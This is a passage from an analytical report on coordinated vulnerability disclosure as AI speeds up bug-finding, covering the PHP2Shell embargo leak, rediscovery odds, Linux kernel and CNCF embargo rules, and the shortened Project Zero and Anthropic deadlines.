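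The lattice review also showed how easily information about embargoed findings can leak. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Mowshowitz reports that Charles Hoskinson, who founded the cryptocurrency project Cardano, said he had been briefed on the paper and posted a hash of its title on 29 November. Unlike the files behind Anthropic's ledger, a title is short enough to guess, and someone had identified it by the next morning. This did little harm because Anthropic published the paper that evening and the attack wasn't practical. Similar carelessness with the title of a practical attack could show an adversary where to look.

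CIRG's membership would complicate access to the secret findings. At least five members work at institutions in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany or France, and the NSA may object to their access. Some members also have business interests. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) notes that Chris Peikert is chief scientific officer at Algorand, a cryptocurrency company that would benefit from knowing early which encryption to abandon. Beyond a review, Peikert has asked AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to the most capable models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. Reports of failures would help people decide which methods to trust, and most could be public.

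Three reviewers with no stake in the outcome could examine the mathematics on the companies' premises, so the whole group wouldn't need to see the weaknesses. They could then publish a short opinion on how long users have to migrate and whether the secrecy is keeping out anyone who could help. If each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the secret, the figure CERT/CC uses as an illustration, three reviewers would add about 0.3 percentage points to the risk. The real risk may be higher, because a mathematical idea is easy to remember and this secret may have to last for months. The companies and the NSA would also have to agree on the reviewers and let them publish their opinion even if neither side likes it.

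## How did the PHP embargo of October 2026 fail?

About 70% of websites whose programming language is known use PHP, so a serious flaw in it is hard to keep secret among everyone who has to prepare. In August 2026, several teams working with AI told PHP's developers about two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. The flaws, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, each scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, and people soon nicknamed the pair PHP2Shell. The embargo was due to end with the release of a patch on 22 October, but it collapsed two days earlier.

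### Seventy days of secrecy

Calif, the security firm that reported the OpenSSL flaw, notified the PHP team on 11 August, according to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*. OpenAI independently traced the problem to the same cause. Wiz, Google's security company, began its own investigation on 19 August and reported its findings five days later. Calif researcher Ryan Austin had used one OpenAI model to analyse PHP's code, and the firm used another, unreleased model to study how attackers might exploit the flaws, according to VietNamNet's *Công ty của kỹ sư người Việt phát hiện lỗ hổng*.

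Developers changed nearly 200 files and wrote more than 10,000 lines of code for the repair, so the organisations that package PHP for others needed time to test it. The PHP project gave the patches in advance to producers of Linux systems and to companies that support old versions of PHP, according to Mynavi News' *PHP、認証不要のリモートコード実行につながる重大脆弱性2件を修正 全ユーザーに即時更新を呼び掛け* (2026). Security companies also took part in the preparations.

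The PHP Foundation, which supports PHP's development, had few people to manage all this. Its executive director, Elizabeth Barron, was its only full-time employee and worked with 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security*. Even so, no leak became public for 70 days.

The Foundation published its account of the failure on 21 October. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the Foundation's times for the leaks and releases. The table adds Cloudflare's action from EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026) and Amazon's observations from Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

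| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identifiers start to spread on a forum and social media |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces a release for 14:00 the next day, 24 hours earlier than planned |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working |
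| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon's decoy servers record the first of several more attempts |
| 21 October, 03:02 | Cloudflare turns on firewall rules for its customers |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP publishes the repaired versions |

PHP moved the release forward one day to get the patch to users quickly while leaving distributors some time to finish their packages. Many organisations took websites offline rather than wait for the patch, including French public bodies, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, the University of Vienna and London's Metropolitan Police. Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the site that carried its own advice on the flaws, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

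### The consultant's post

The best-known leak was a post on Hacker News, a technology forum, by a user called petecooper. He wrote that PHP would disclose two maximum-severity flaws on 22 October, and he gave their identifiers. He said the flaws affected versions as old as PHP 5 and could let an attacker take over a server, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. He didn't explain how they worked.

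The date he posted, 22 October, was PHP's original date, so it was correct at the time. Infosecurity Magazine treated it as a mistake because PHP had since announced 21 October. His severity score of 10 was too high.

Petecooper later apologised and took full responsibility. He described himself as a self-employed consultant with no connection to the organisations involved. He had wanted to warn others who follow PHP's four-week release cycle that the coming update was urgent. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reproduced a post in which he wrote, "My contact had told me there was no embargo." His contact had heard the same from a contact of her own.

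If the consultant's account is accurate, the information passed through at least two people before it reached him, and the restriction had been lost by the time his contact heard the news. The person who told his contact may have been an authorised recipient who misunderstood the terms, or may have heard the news from someone who left them out. Nobody has publicly identified the person who first dropped the restriction, and the consultant's account is the only evidence for this chain.

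It is believable that he didn't know about the embargo, because people who knowingly break one don't usually expect to be thanked for the warning. But he still had reason to ask PHP whether he could mention the two flaws, since they were very serious and, with publication two days away, obviously not public yet.

The consultant also did not need most of what he received. The date and the severity were enough for his warning, and PHP published both at 19:30 that evening. If PHP had announced them a week ahead, as OpenSSL did in June, he could have linked to an official notice.

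He wasn't the only person to leak the news, as Tom's Hardware points out, and people who already knew about the flaws soon confirmed it. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, wrote on X that since the news was out, he could say there was a flaw in the core of PHP and that only PHP 8 would receive patches. Benjamin Harris, chief executive of the security company watchTowr, told BleepingComputer that the flaws were real and gave the planned publication time, according to TechRadar's *Website admins across the world bracing for impact* (2026). He withheld the technical details.

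These confirmations helped administrators take the warning seriously, but they also showed attackers that an anonymous forum post was worth their time. PHP was the right organisation to decide whether to take that risk, and it published its own notice a few hours after the identifiers began to spread. Roth, Harris and the consultant all gave a severity of 10 rather than PHP's final 9.2, so they may have been relying on the same early assessment. It's unclear how Roth and watchTowr learned of the flaws, or under what terms.

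Calif's mistake half an hour after PHP's notice probably gave attackers more help. The firm deleted its video, but copies spread on social media, and the Foundation believes they helped people work out the attack method. Xataka describes the demonstration as limited.

### Chainguard's decision

Chainguard supplies container images, which are packages of software ready to run on a server. Like other distributors, it had received the patch early so that its users could update as soon as the embargo ended. But it published images containing the fix six hours and 19 minutes before the agreed time.

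The consultant says he was told that there was no embargo. Chainguard was an authorised recipient. According to Tom's Hardware, its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, wrote on LinkedIn that the early release was his own decision, made after talking to several other researchers. A later Tom's Hardware article says Chainguard broke the embargo by accident, but that is hard to reconcile with Lorenc's account.

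Lorenc's defence was that Chainguard published the fix for everyone, not only its customers, and told the other participants immediately afterwards. Making the images public avoided one kind of unfairness, since nobody had to pay for protection, but the images only helped people who could switch to Chainguard's software. Websites running PHP from another distributor still had to wait. The other participants had no chance to object or to release their own fixes at the same time, because Lorenc told them only after publishing.

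The PHP Foundation accused Chainguard of disregarding weeks of coordinated work. It said attackers could analyse the compiled software to infer what the patch had changed, before most users could install a repaired version. The Foundation had organised the embargo, so it isn't a neutral judge of a company that broke it. But this objection doesn't depend on trusting the Foundation, because attackers routinely study patches this way.

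Chainguard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Handling Policy* (2026), last updated on 22 May, offers a possible justification because it lets the company shorten a disclosure timeline if attackers are exploiting a flaw or if details are already public. By 07:41 the identifiers had been public for more than 16 hours, copies of Calif's video were circulating, and Amazon and Cloudflare had recorded attempted attacks. It isn't clear how much of this Lorenc knew.

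The policy is a weak defence, however. It also commits Chainguard to notifying the reporter of any change and continuing to coordinate. It doesn't require notice before release, but notice afterwards leaves very little to coordinate. More importantly, one participant's policy can't cancel an agreement with the others. PHP had publicly reserved the right to release early if details came out or attacks began, so Lorenc could have sent PHP whatever evidence he had and asked for an immediate release.

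The strongest argument for Chainguard is that such a request might have taken hours, and if attackers already had a working exploit, users would have been exposed to it during the delay. But the PHP team said it hadn't seen a working exploit in public use when it released the fixes. On that evidence, the information Chainguard revealed to attackers outweighed the protection it gave its users.

### Cloudflare and its competitors

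Cloudflare had deployed a defence before Chainguard did, turning on firewall rules for its customers' websites more than four and a half hours earlier, after seeing traffic aimed at the flaws. Cloudflare (2026) openly described the rules as protection deployed before public disclosure. It might have written them from advance details, the hostile traffic, or both.

Fastly, a Cloudflare competitor, objected to early defences of this kind. *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship*, published by Fastly, argues that a rule running across a large network can reveal a flaw, because anyone can send test requests and see which ones it blocks. Attackers can then look for websites that the rule doesn't protect. Fastly doesn't name the company it is criticising, but its complaint about a "blanket mitigation deployment" on live traffic fits Cloudflare better than Chainguard, whose users choose when to install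 its images.

Fastly's technical warning is sound and resembles Microsoft's reason for making MAPP members hold back their attack signatures. It carries less weight here because Cloudflare acted after hostile traffic had appeared. If at least some attackers already knew what to send, hiding the rule would mainly have kept other attackers from learning it, while leaving Cloudflare's customers unprotected. Fastly also claims, without offering evidence, that Cloudflare deployed the rule early because it wanted to be first, and then recommends its own way of treating customers.

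Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* criticises people with privileged knowledge for rushing to break the news. It approves of the company, apparently watchTowr, that confirmed the leak but withheld technical details, and faults an independent researcher who published a proof of concept before the release. It argues that when a company uses early access for marketing, it leaves every customer outside the informed group exposed for hours.

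Akamai competes with Cloudflare and Fastly but is a partner of Chainguard, which it doesn't name in its criticism. In July it joined Athena, a coalition that Chainguard leads. Chainguard (2026) says Athena pools findings, builds fixes under embargo and gives security companies a private feed of unpublished flaws to help them prepare defences. Akamai's chief security officer welcomed the chance to protect customers with "pre-embargo hardened software". Akamai also says it has tested its products against flaws that Chainguard told it about. It therefore has a business reason to want trusted firms to receive findings early, and perhaps also to avoid embarrassing the partner that supplies them.

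Fastly and Akamai may be right, but both sell protection to the kind of customer Cloudflare was protecting, so their criticism isn't an independent finding about who broke the embargo.

### What the attacks show

Amazon runs a network of decoy servers, called MadPot, that records what attackers do. On 21 October its analysts searched those records and found that someone had tried to exploit the PHP flaws on 17 October, according to Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay*. The attempt came through a commercial service that hides its users' addresses. Amazon thought this suggested a malicious actor, but said publicly that it didn't know how the person had learned of the exploit, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before* (2026).

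None of the known leaks can explain that attempt, because it happened three days before the first of them. There may have been an earlier, undiscovered leak, or someone may have found the flaws independently, as OpenAI and Wiz had in August. It could also have been a test by someone who knew about the flaws legitimately, since researchers also hide their addresses, though Amazon considered that less likely. The attempt shows that someone outside Amazon knew something about the flaws on 17 October, but not how they learned it.

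The attempts on 21 October are easier to connect with the leaks. Amazon recorded several between 02:00 and 08:00, and differences among them suggested more than one attacker. They began about 11 hours after the identifiers spread and six hours after Calif's video, so the leaks may well have helped. Chainguard's images can't have caused the attempts before 07:41. Amazon couldn't tell whether any of the attempts would have worked on a real website.

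Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, reported thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement. The number rose to tens of thousands within 45 minutes after the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and later millions. The steepest rise therefore followed PHP's own publication. Attackers would have learned just as much from that publication a day later if nobody had leaked anything.

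Barron said she knew of no successful attack when Amazon published its findings. The security company Sophos announced one but withdrew the claim on 22 October after deciding it had seen only scanning and failed attempts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. The first confirmed successful attack came to light around 26 October, when decoy servers run by the researcher Adel Karimi captured it. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reported that a second expert, Marcus Hutchins, had confirmed it. The affected server was running an unpatched version of PHP.

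More serious attacks followed. Check Point, a network security vendor, traced attacks on its products back to 30 October, and some of the attackers installed backdoors or destructive tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Other attackers targeted Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose administrative pages were open to the internet. Suspected China-linked hackers used the flaws to enter a network affiliated with the US government, according to Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). About three weeks after the patch, ITPro counted only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought people had overestimated the danger.

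These break-ins came days or weeks after the patch. The leaks may have given the attackers a head start of up to 23 hours, but slow updating gave them much longer. On 19 November, the internet-scanning company Censys still classed more than half of over 50 million exposed servers as unpatched. The clearest harm from the leaks was the disruption on 20 and 21 October, when distributors lost a day of preparation and administrators had to defend their websites against flaws that nobody had yet explained to them.

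### What a tighter rule could have prevented

The consultant's post was the part of the failure that a tighter definition of access had the best chance of preventing. If PHP had required recipients to name the people they informed and to get approval before adding anyone, the news might never have reached his contact's contact. This would have worked only if recipients followed the rule and passed it on with the finding. Someone already repeating the news without permission would have ignored a narrower rule too.

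The same rule might have kept the finding from Roth and watchTowr if they received it officially and had no part in preparing the fix. If they heard about it informally, their cases are further examples of people passing the finding on without control.

No reasonable definition of need-to-know would have excluded Calif, which found the flaws and needed the demonstration to prove they were serious. Requiring a second person to approve anything about PHP before it went online could have caught Calif's mistake, but that rule would govern publishing rather than access.

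Chainguard would also have passed most tests of need, because it distributed PHP and had a fix to prepare. But the other participants could have noticed that since May, Chainguard had publicly reserved the right to shorten embargoes in certain circumstances. PHP could have followed CERT/CC's advice and sent the patch closer to the release, or asked Chainguard to waive that right for this case before sending it. Chainguard might have agreed and still broken the embargo, but it couldn't have cited its policy as justification.

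Cloudflare's case was about what a company may do with its knowledge of embargoed flaws. A rule like Xen's on installing fixes early could have specified whether a company may turn on a visible defence before publication, and who decides once attacks begin. Nobody can tell whether any access rule would have stopped the attempt on 17 October without knowing how the person behind it learned of the flaws.

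PHP could also have kept less of the information secret. In November, its security team announced the date and time of the next release in advance and said the release would fix critical flaws. It withheld the technical details and the fixed version numbers until the patches came out. An administrator who wanted to warn others that month could repeat what PHP had made public.

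## Is restricting access still worthwhile when others can find the same flaw?

A need-to-know rule controls what people learn from those handling a finding. It can't stop others from finding the same flaw independently, as OpenAI and Wiz did with the PHP flaws that Calif had already reported. Restricting access achieves less as rediscovery becomes more likely, and AI makes rediscovery more likely because anyone with a similar model can run a similar search.

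### How leaks and rediscovery combine

In CERT/CC's illustration, if each of *n* recipients has an independent chance *p* of leaking, the chance that none of them leaks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To include rediscovery, let *r* be the chance that an outsider finds the flaw during the embargo and publishes it or uses it in an attack. The chance that the flaw stays secret is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ(1 − *r*).

The table uses CERT/CC's figure of one in a thousand for *p*. Nobody has measured *r*, so the values of 0.3 and 0.7 are only illustrations.

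| Recipients | Chance of secrecy if *r* = 0 | If *r* = 0.3 | If *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 69% | 30% |
| 100 | 90% | 63% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 26% | 11% |
| 1,643 (vendors notified about Log4j) | 19% | 14% | 6% |

If nobody else can find the flaw, cutting the list from 100 recipients to 10 raises the chance that it stays secret from about 90% to 99%. If there is a 30% chance that someone else finds it (*r* = 0.3), the same cut raises the chance of secrecy from about 63% to 69%, and even a group that never leaked couldn't get above 70%.

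Rediscovery also strengthens the case for admitting one more recipient. Adding an eleventh party to a group of ten lowers the chance of secrecy by about 0.1 percentage points if *r* is zero, and by 0.07 points if *r* is 0.3. In the second case, the newcomer is worth admitting if early access lets it prevent more than 0.07% of the harm that a leak would cause. A hosting company that can shield thousands of websites should easily prevent that much. Its defence is also worth more when rediscovery is likely, because it protects those websites from an attacker who found the flaw without a leak. But in that case an applicant with a one-in-twenty chance of leaking would lower the chance of secrecy by about 3.5 points, which is much harder to justify.

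Treating each leak or rediscovery as independent of the others is a simplification. If all the recipients read the finding on one server, a single break-in exposes it, and removing 90 of them barely reduces that risk. One leak can also prompt others, as when security researchers confirmed the PHP leak because the news was already out. A leak also makes rediscovery more likely, because a hint about where to look saves an outsider much of the work.

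The formula also leaves out time. Suppose *r* is 0.3 for a 90-day embargo and outsiders are equally likely to find the flaw on any day. Over 30 days, *r* falls to about 0.11, and the flaw has an 80% chance of staying secret with 100 recipients. With 10 recipients and the full 90 days, the chance is only 69%. This supports CERT/CC's advice that a short embargo is more reliable than a short list, if the maintainer can finish the patch in time.

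### How often people find the same flaw

In April 2026, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let people complete purchases at an online store without paying. The company replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. This is only one flaw at an unnamed company, and people are more likely to write about a striking coincidence than an ordinary report. It's unclear how many of the eleven used AI.

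Different people often found the same flaw before AI could help them. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, a post on the security blog Rants of a deranged squirrel, describes a Windows flaw from 2009 that at least six parties discovered independently. Popular products attract many researchers, with or without AI.

Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's reward programme for people who find flaws in its products now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. But it doesn't give the number of duplicates or of reports overall. If all reports had also risen fifteenfold, a given report would be no more likely to be a duplicate than before. The figure shows that Google's staff have far more repeated work, but *r* can't be calculated from it.

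Maintainers' experience suggests that different people are finding the same flaws at around the same time. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, wrote in May that the kernel's security team had received up to three reports of one issue within two days. Bachmeyer (2026) recalled on the oss-security mailing list that Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at Red Hat, had seen several independent groups using AI report the same issue while it was still under embargo. Both men handle such reports first-hand, but neither said how often this happens.

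A duplicate report doesn't necessarily end the secrecy, because the second finder has also gone to the maintainer and may agree to the embargo. Counting duplicates therefore overstates the danger in one respect, but it also misses attackers, who have no reason to report the flaws they find. Anthropic has described a rising rate of rediscovery without giving the rate. It could help by publishing how often somebody else has already reported the flaws it finds, and how soon the second report follows the first.

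### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

People often cite two Linux cases from spring 2026 as proof that embargoes no longer work. In both, a flaw let an ordinary user of a machine take complete control of it.

The Xint Code team found Copy Fail with an AI scan that took about an hour, and published it on 29 April. CISA listed it as exploited two days later, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*. The kernel's developers had already released a fix, but nobody had told the producers of Linux systems that it was urgent. Solar Designer (2026) worked out that Copy Fail was one of 168 flaws the kernel team had scored for severity on 25 April. It scored 7.8 out of 10 and the others scored between 7.1 and 9.8, so it didn't stand out.

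Solar Designer would have liked a direct message to the linux-distros list about a week before publication. He runs the list, so he has an interest in people using it, but his argument is sound. The fix was already public, but distributors didn't know which of the 168 flaws was about to attract wide attention. A private warning could have given a few of them several days to prepare.

Dirty Frag consists of two flaws. Hyunwoo Kim reported them privately to the kernel's developers on 29 and 30 April and posted the patches on a public mailing list for review, as the kernel's process requires. About nine hours after Kim's second report, Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported the same flaw, according to a timeline in Laovakul and Pawanawiwat's *Dirty Frag*. The rediscovery helped with the repair, because Chen then proposed the approach that the developers adopted.

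On 7 May, Kim told the linux-distros list about the two flaws, with publication planned for 12 May. Somebody outside the group published a working attack for one of them that day. Kim had agreed with the distributors to release everything if this happened, and he did. The other flaw still had no fix in the kernel, and most of the large distributors didn't have updates ready.

The Decoder attributes the broken embargo to third parties who independently found the same kind of flaw. SiCk, a researcher who published one of the early attacks, wrote in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026) that he had instead worked from the public fix after another researcher, Brad Spengler, likened it to Copy Fail. He said he had no contact with anyone under the embargo and didn't know about the planned date. Sam James (2026) of Gentoo welcomed the correction and thought the case showed how quickly people now turn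 fixes into attacks.

If SiCk's account is right, his attack is evidence of how fast people can study a patch, but little evidence of how often they find a flaw without one. A stricter membership rule for linux-distros couldn't have prevented the attack, because the patches had been public for a week before anyone notified the list. The embargo therefore mainly protected Kim's own write-up and attack code.

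### Should flaws found by AI be public from the start?

Members of the oss-security mailing list had been arguing about this since 28 April. In the message where he worried about AI services, Stanley said he was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find a flaw that AI had found, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo.

Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, arguing that maintainers should treat a bug found by a model as already known, because a model that finds it for an honest researcher can also find it for an attacker. Tarreau (2026) wrote that he was increasingly doing this. He removed unnecessary details from the description of a fix and released the fix immediately, because users stay exposed while everyone waits. He thought determination mattered more than the strength of the model, since a patient attacker could run a small model several times.

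Aisle, an AI security company, has some evidence for Tarreau's view. It gave eight models the code containing a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight detected the problem, including a very cheap one. But Aisle had already isolated the faulty code. An attacker would have to find it within the rest of FreeBSD, which is much harder.

Dahlman wanted to distinguish flaws by how much they cost to find. Many people could probably find a flaw that a small model can find on a desktop computer, but they may not be able to find one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars. He also doubted that ending embargoes would reduce anyone's workload. Maintainers would still have to write the patches, and they would be interrupted more often if every report became a public emergency.

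Later in the discussion, Bachmeyer answered that secrecy also slows the work. Developers have to keep the report off their usual systems and can't ask for help freely, so an embargo can delay the patch it is meant to allow time for. The disagreement depends on this delay, because publishing a report tells every attacker about the flaw, while an embargo leaves them to find it. Publishing early therefore makes sense only if it speeds up the repair enough to compensate.

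#### The kernel's rule

Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, proposed on 6 May that any security bug found with ordinary AI tools should be public. One reason, besides rediscovery, was that people who report to a private list can't see what others have sent, so they send the same bugs again, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*.

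Tarreau thought Torvalds was "only 99.9%" right and wanted an exception for someone who had worked hard with a tool to find an unusual flaw. He admitted the exception would be difficult to write, because most reporters wrongly believed they had done something exceptional. Joshua Peisach (2026) objected that even if anyone could find a flaw, few people have. Announcing it draws attention it might never have received.

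*Security bugs*, the Linux kernel's guide for reporters, explains that several researchers tend to find the same bug at once when they use AI, often on the same day. The kernel's developers have dropped the need-to-know rule for these bugs, except for the most dangerous item, the code that triggers the bug, which reporters share only with maintainers who ask for it. This applies even when reporters have good reasons to think that nobody else knows of the bug.

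Coopersmith noted that the makers of three widely used programs for looking up internet addresses seemed to have reached similar conclusions. Public reporting suits a project like Linux, which has many developers who can respond. For a small library with one volunteer, publication would attract few helpers and alert just as many attackers.

Dahlman's distinction is the better principle, but a maintainer can't easily check how hard a flaw was to find, and repeating the discovery gets easier as models improve. Duplicate reports are easier to observe. Bachmeyer suggested that a second report could be a signal to drop the embargo and work faster. A project could start with a short embargo and end it early if someone else reports the flaw, although not receiving a second report wouldn't prove that no attacker knew about it.

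### The shorter deadlines of November 2026

Two of the best-known vulnerability finders kept embargoes but shortened them. Google Project Zero announced its change on 13 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. Anthropic followed three days later with *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

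| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Previous deadline | 90 days, and up to 30 more after a patch | 90 days |
| New deadline | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others, for reports sent from 1 January 2027 |
| Full details | On the deadline, patched or not | Usually 30 days after a patch, previously 45 |
| More time | Rarely, for hardware | 14 days on request if the maintainer is making progress, and longer in special cases |

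Anthropic and Project Zero both gave rediscovery as a reason. Anthropic argued that the old deadlines assumed people wrote fixes at human speed and nobody else was likely to find the same bug. Project Zero added that attackers can now turn a patch into a working attack almost immediately, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, so it stopped giving users an extra month to install a patch before publishing the details. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and can no longer negotiate with vendors over each one.

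Dirty Frag supports Project Zero's view that skilled attackers don't need a write-up. But a full explanation can help less skilled attackers, so Anthropic's delay in publishing details after a patch probably protects some users who are slow to update.

Project Zero and Anthropic also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Project Zero ignores severity, reasoning that a severe flaw is no easier to find than a minor one, while Anthropic gives severe flaws a shorter deadline. A severe flaw does more damage both if an attacker finds it during the embargo and if the finder publishes it before a patch exists, so severity alone doesn't show which deadline is right. It is still a good reason for a maintainer to fix that flaw first.

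#### Can maintainers keep up?

Vendors warned Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed bugs to attackers. They also said they might have to fix the bugs it reported before more serious ones, and that some vendors might stop trying to meet the deadline. Project Zero responded by introducing the change in stages. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure windows*.

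Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had fixed every bug her team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. That is encouraging, but her team checks its reports carefully and sends several a week for a given target. On Anthropic's dashboard, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports by 2 November, far more than they had patched, which suggests repairing flaws takes longer than reading the reports. Some of the reports were recent, so the dashboard doesn't show how many maintainers would miss a 30-day deadline.

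Anthropic has tried to reduce the pressure. It agrees on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings, includes a suggested patch where it can, and will negotiate dates for software that is hard to update, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. It is also giving maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that have already passed the old deadline. The suggested patch, if correct, is probably the most useful of these measures, because a maintainer can review a fix faster than write one.

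Shorter deadlines also leave less time for notifying people in stages. OpenSSL usually gives distributors two weeks' notice. To keep doing so under a 30-day deadline, it would have to finish a patch in 16 days. By its own dates, it published 43 days after Calif's report, which would fit the new policy only with the full 14-day extension. A project that can't work faster will have to shorten its distributors' notice or involve them while the patch is still changing.

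Under Project Zero's schedule, the details will become public even if there is no patch. This gives a hosting company that can block attacks a stronger claim to early notice than it had under the old rules, because its defence may be the only one its customers have on the day of publication.

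## How can an access rule be written and enforced?

Shorter deadlines leave less time to argue about who may see a finding, so a project needs a written rule before the first report arrives. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source projects for running software in the cloud, offers a template of about 200 words. The template is a useful starting point, but it doesn't define several of its most important terms.

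### The CNCF template, clause by clause

The first sentence of CNCF's *Embargo Policy* binds a project's security contacts and "others defined below", but the rest of the policy doesn't define those others. A companion template, CNCF's *Notice of Embargo*, is addressed to distributors and service providers who subscribe to advance notices, which suggests that they are the others.

The policy forbids these people from sharing information outside the group "without need-to-know and advance notice". It doesn't specify what counts as a need, who judges it, whom to notify or how far ahead. An engineer at a distributor could decide that a colleague in customer support needs the report, notify the security contacts by email, forward the report a minute later and reasonably claim to have followed the rule.

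The next clause is stricter. Recipients may not publish the information, share it or hint at it without "the list's explicit approval", whereas the first sentence only requires them to give notice. CNCF probably meant both conditions to apply, but someone in a hurry could follow only the easier one. It's also unclear whether one member can approve for everybody.

These limits last until the publication date and time the list has agreed. The project may extend its timeline if the problem is complex, if the project lacks expertise, or for "other reasons", and it must tell the person who submitted the report. The policy sets no maximum. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles*, part of the Vultron protocol, forbids participants from using repeated extensions to delay publication indefinitely.

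After an accidental leak, the recipient must tell the security contacts exactly what leaked and to whom, and the project then reviews what went wrong. These details matter because a leaked identifier requires a different response from leaked attack code. But the clause sets no deadline, and the word "inadvertently" excludes deliberate leaks. Openwall requires members of linux-distros to inform both the reporter and the list urgently, investigate the leak and explain how they will prevent another.

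Finally, CNCF immediately removes anyone who breaks the rule, with no exception for accidents. A volunteer who emails the wrong person and reports it would lose their place. A project would probably hear about more leaks if it removed people only for deliberate, repeated or concealed ones.

The notice that goes with the policy sends every subscriber the same message, including a proof of concept with exact code or commands. A distributor can use this to test a patch, but a service provider that only has to schedule an update has no use for it. The notice forbids recipients from releasing public patches early but doesn't specify whether they may patch their own servers. The restriction is in the same message as the finding, so it is harder to lose than it was in the PHP case.

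CNCF's *Security resources for projects* warns that projects must customise the templates. Porter, a tool for packaging cloud applications, published an *embargo policy* that still contains the phrase "others defined below". A project adapting the template could fill the gaps like this:

| CNCF's wording | What a project should add |
|---|---|
| "others defined below" | The organisations and the individuals in them |
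| "need-to-know" | The task the person must carry out before publication |
| "advance notice" | Whom to notify, and a duty to wait for the reply |
| "the list's explicit approval" | The person who can approve, and a deputy |
| "other reasons" | A date after which nobody may extend the embargo |

### Embargoes, contracts and sanctions

A project can remove someone who breaks a policy like CNCF's, but it usually can't sue them. According to CERT/CC, breaking a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) can carry civil or even criminal penalties, but embargoes are voluntary, and participants may leave at any time for any reason.

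When a participant leaves an embargo, the embargo continues among the others, who should stop sending that participant information about the case. The departing participant should still keep the embargoed information secret and tell the others whether it intends to do so. If it announces that it will publish the next day, Vultron gives the others no way to stop it.

They can, however, refuse to work with it again. This is Vultron's main sanction, and CERT/CC explains it with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other if they play only once. If they expect to play many times, each has a reason to cooperate, because the other can retaliate in the next round.

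The Linux kernel's team for hardware flaws, such as Spectre, also relies on exclusion to enforce its rules. The kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues* explains that the team isn't a formal body and so can't sign NDAs. Developers instead pledge to follow a memorandum of understanding. Anyone who breaks it is removed from the current case and the related mailing lists, and excluded from all future cases. The documentation calls this "a highly effective deterrent in our community" without giving evidence, but the claim is plausible for a small group of specialists who need to keep working together.

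Exclusion is less of a deterrent to a consultant who expects to see only one embargoed finding in her career. It can also hurt people who leaked nothing, because an excluded vendor's customers get their fix late when its product has the flaw.

A milder response is to tell an unreliable participant later. In July 2017 Mathy Vanhoef told the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, about KRACK, a weakness in the encryption that protects Wi-Fi. OpenBSD's leader, Theo de Raadt, complained that it was discouraging to hold back a finished patch for a month, and Vanhoef let the project release it quietly. He later regretted this, because others might have found the flaw by studying the patch. According to his account in a mailing-list post, *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability*, he decided to notify OpenBSD closer to the end of future embargoes. Because OpenBSD had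 his permission, this was more a precaution than a punishment, but it still gave the project less time to prepare.

#### When a contract helps

A contract is worthwhile when a recipient will hold many findings for a long time, as Anthropic's outside security firms do. It can require the firm to delete files, keep client teams apart and report a break-in within a day, and it gives the source a legal remedy if the firm doesn't. But contracts are impractical in a case as large as Log4j, and a court can't make findings secret again after they have been published.

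#### When a contract silences people

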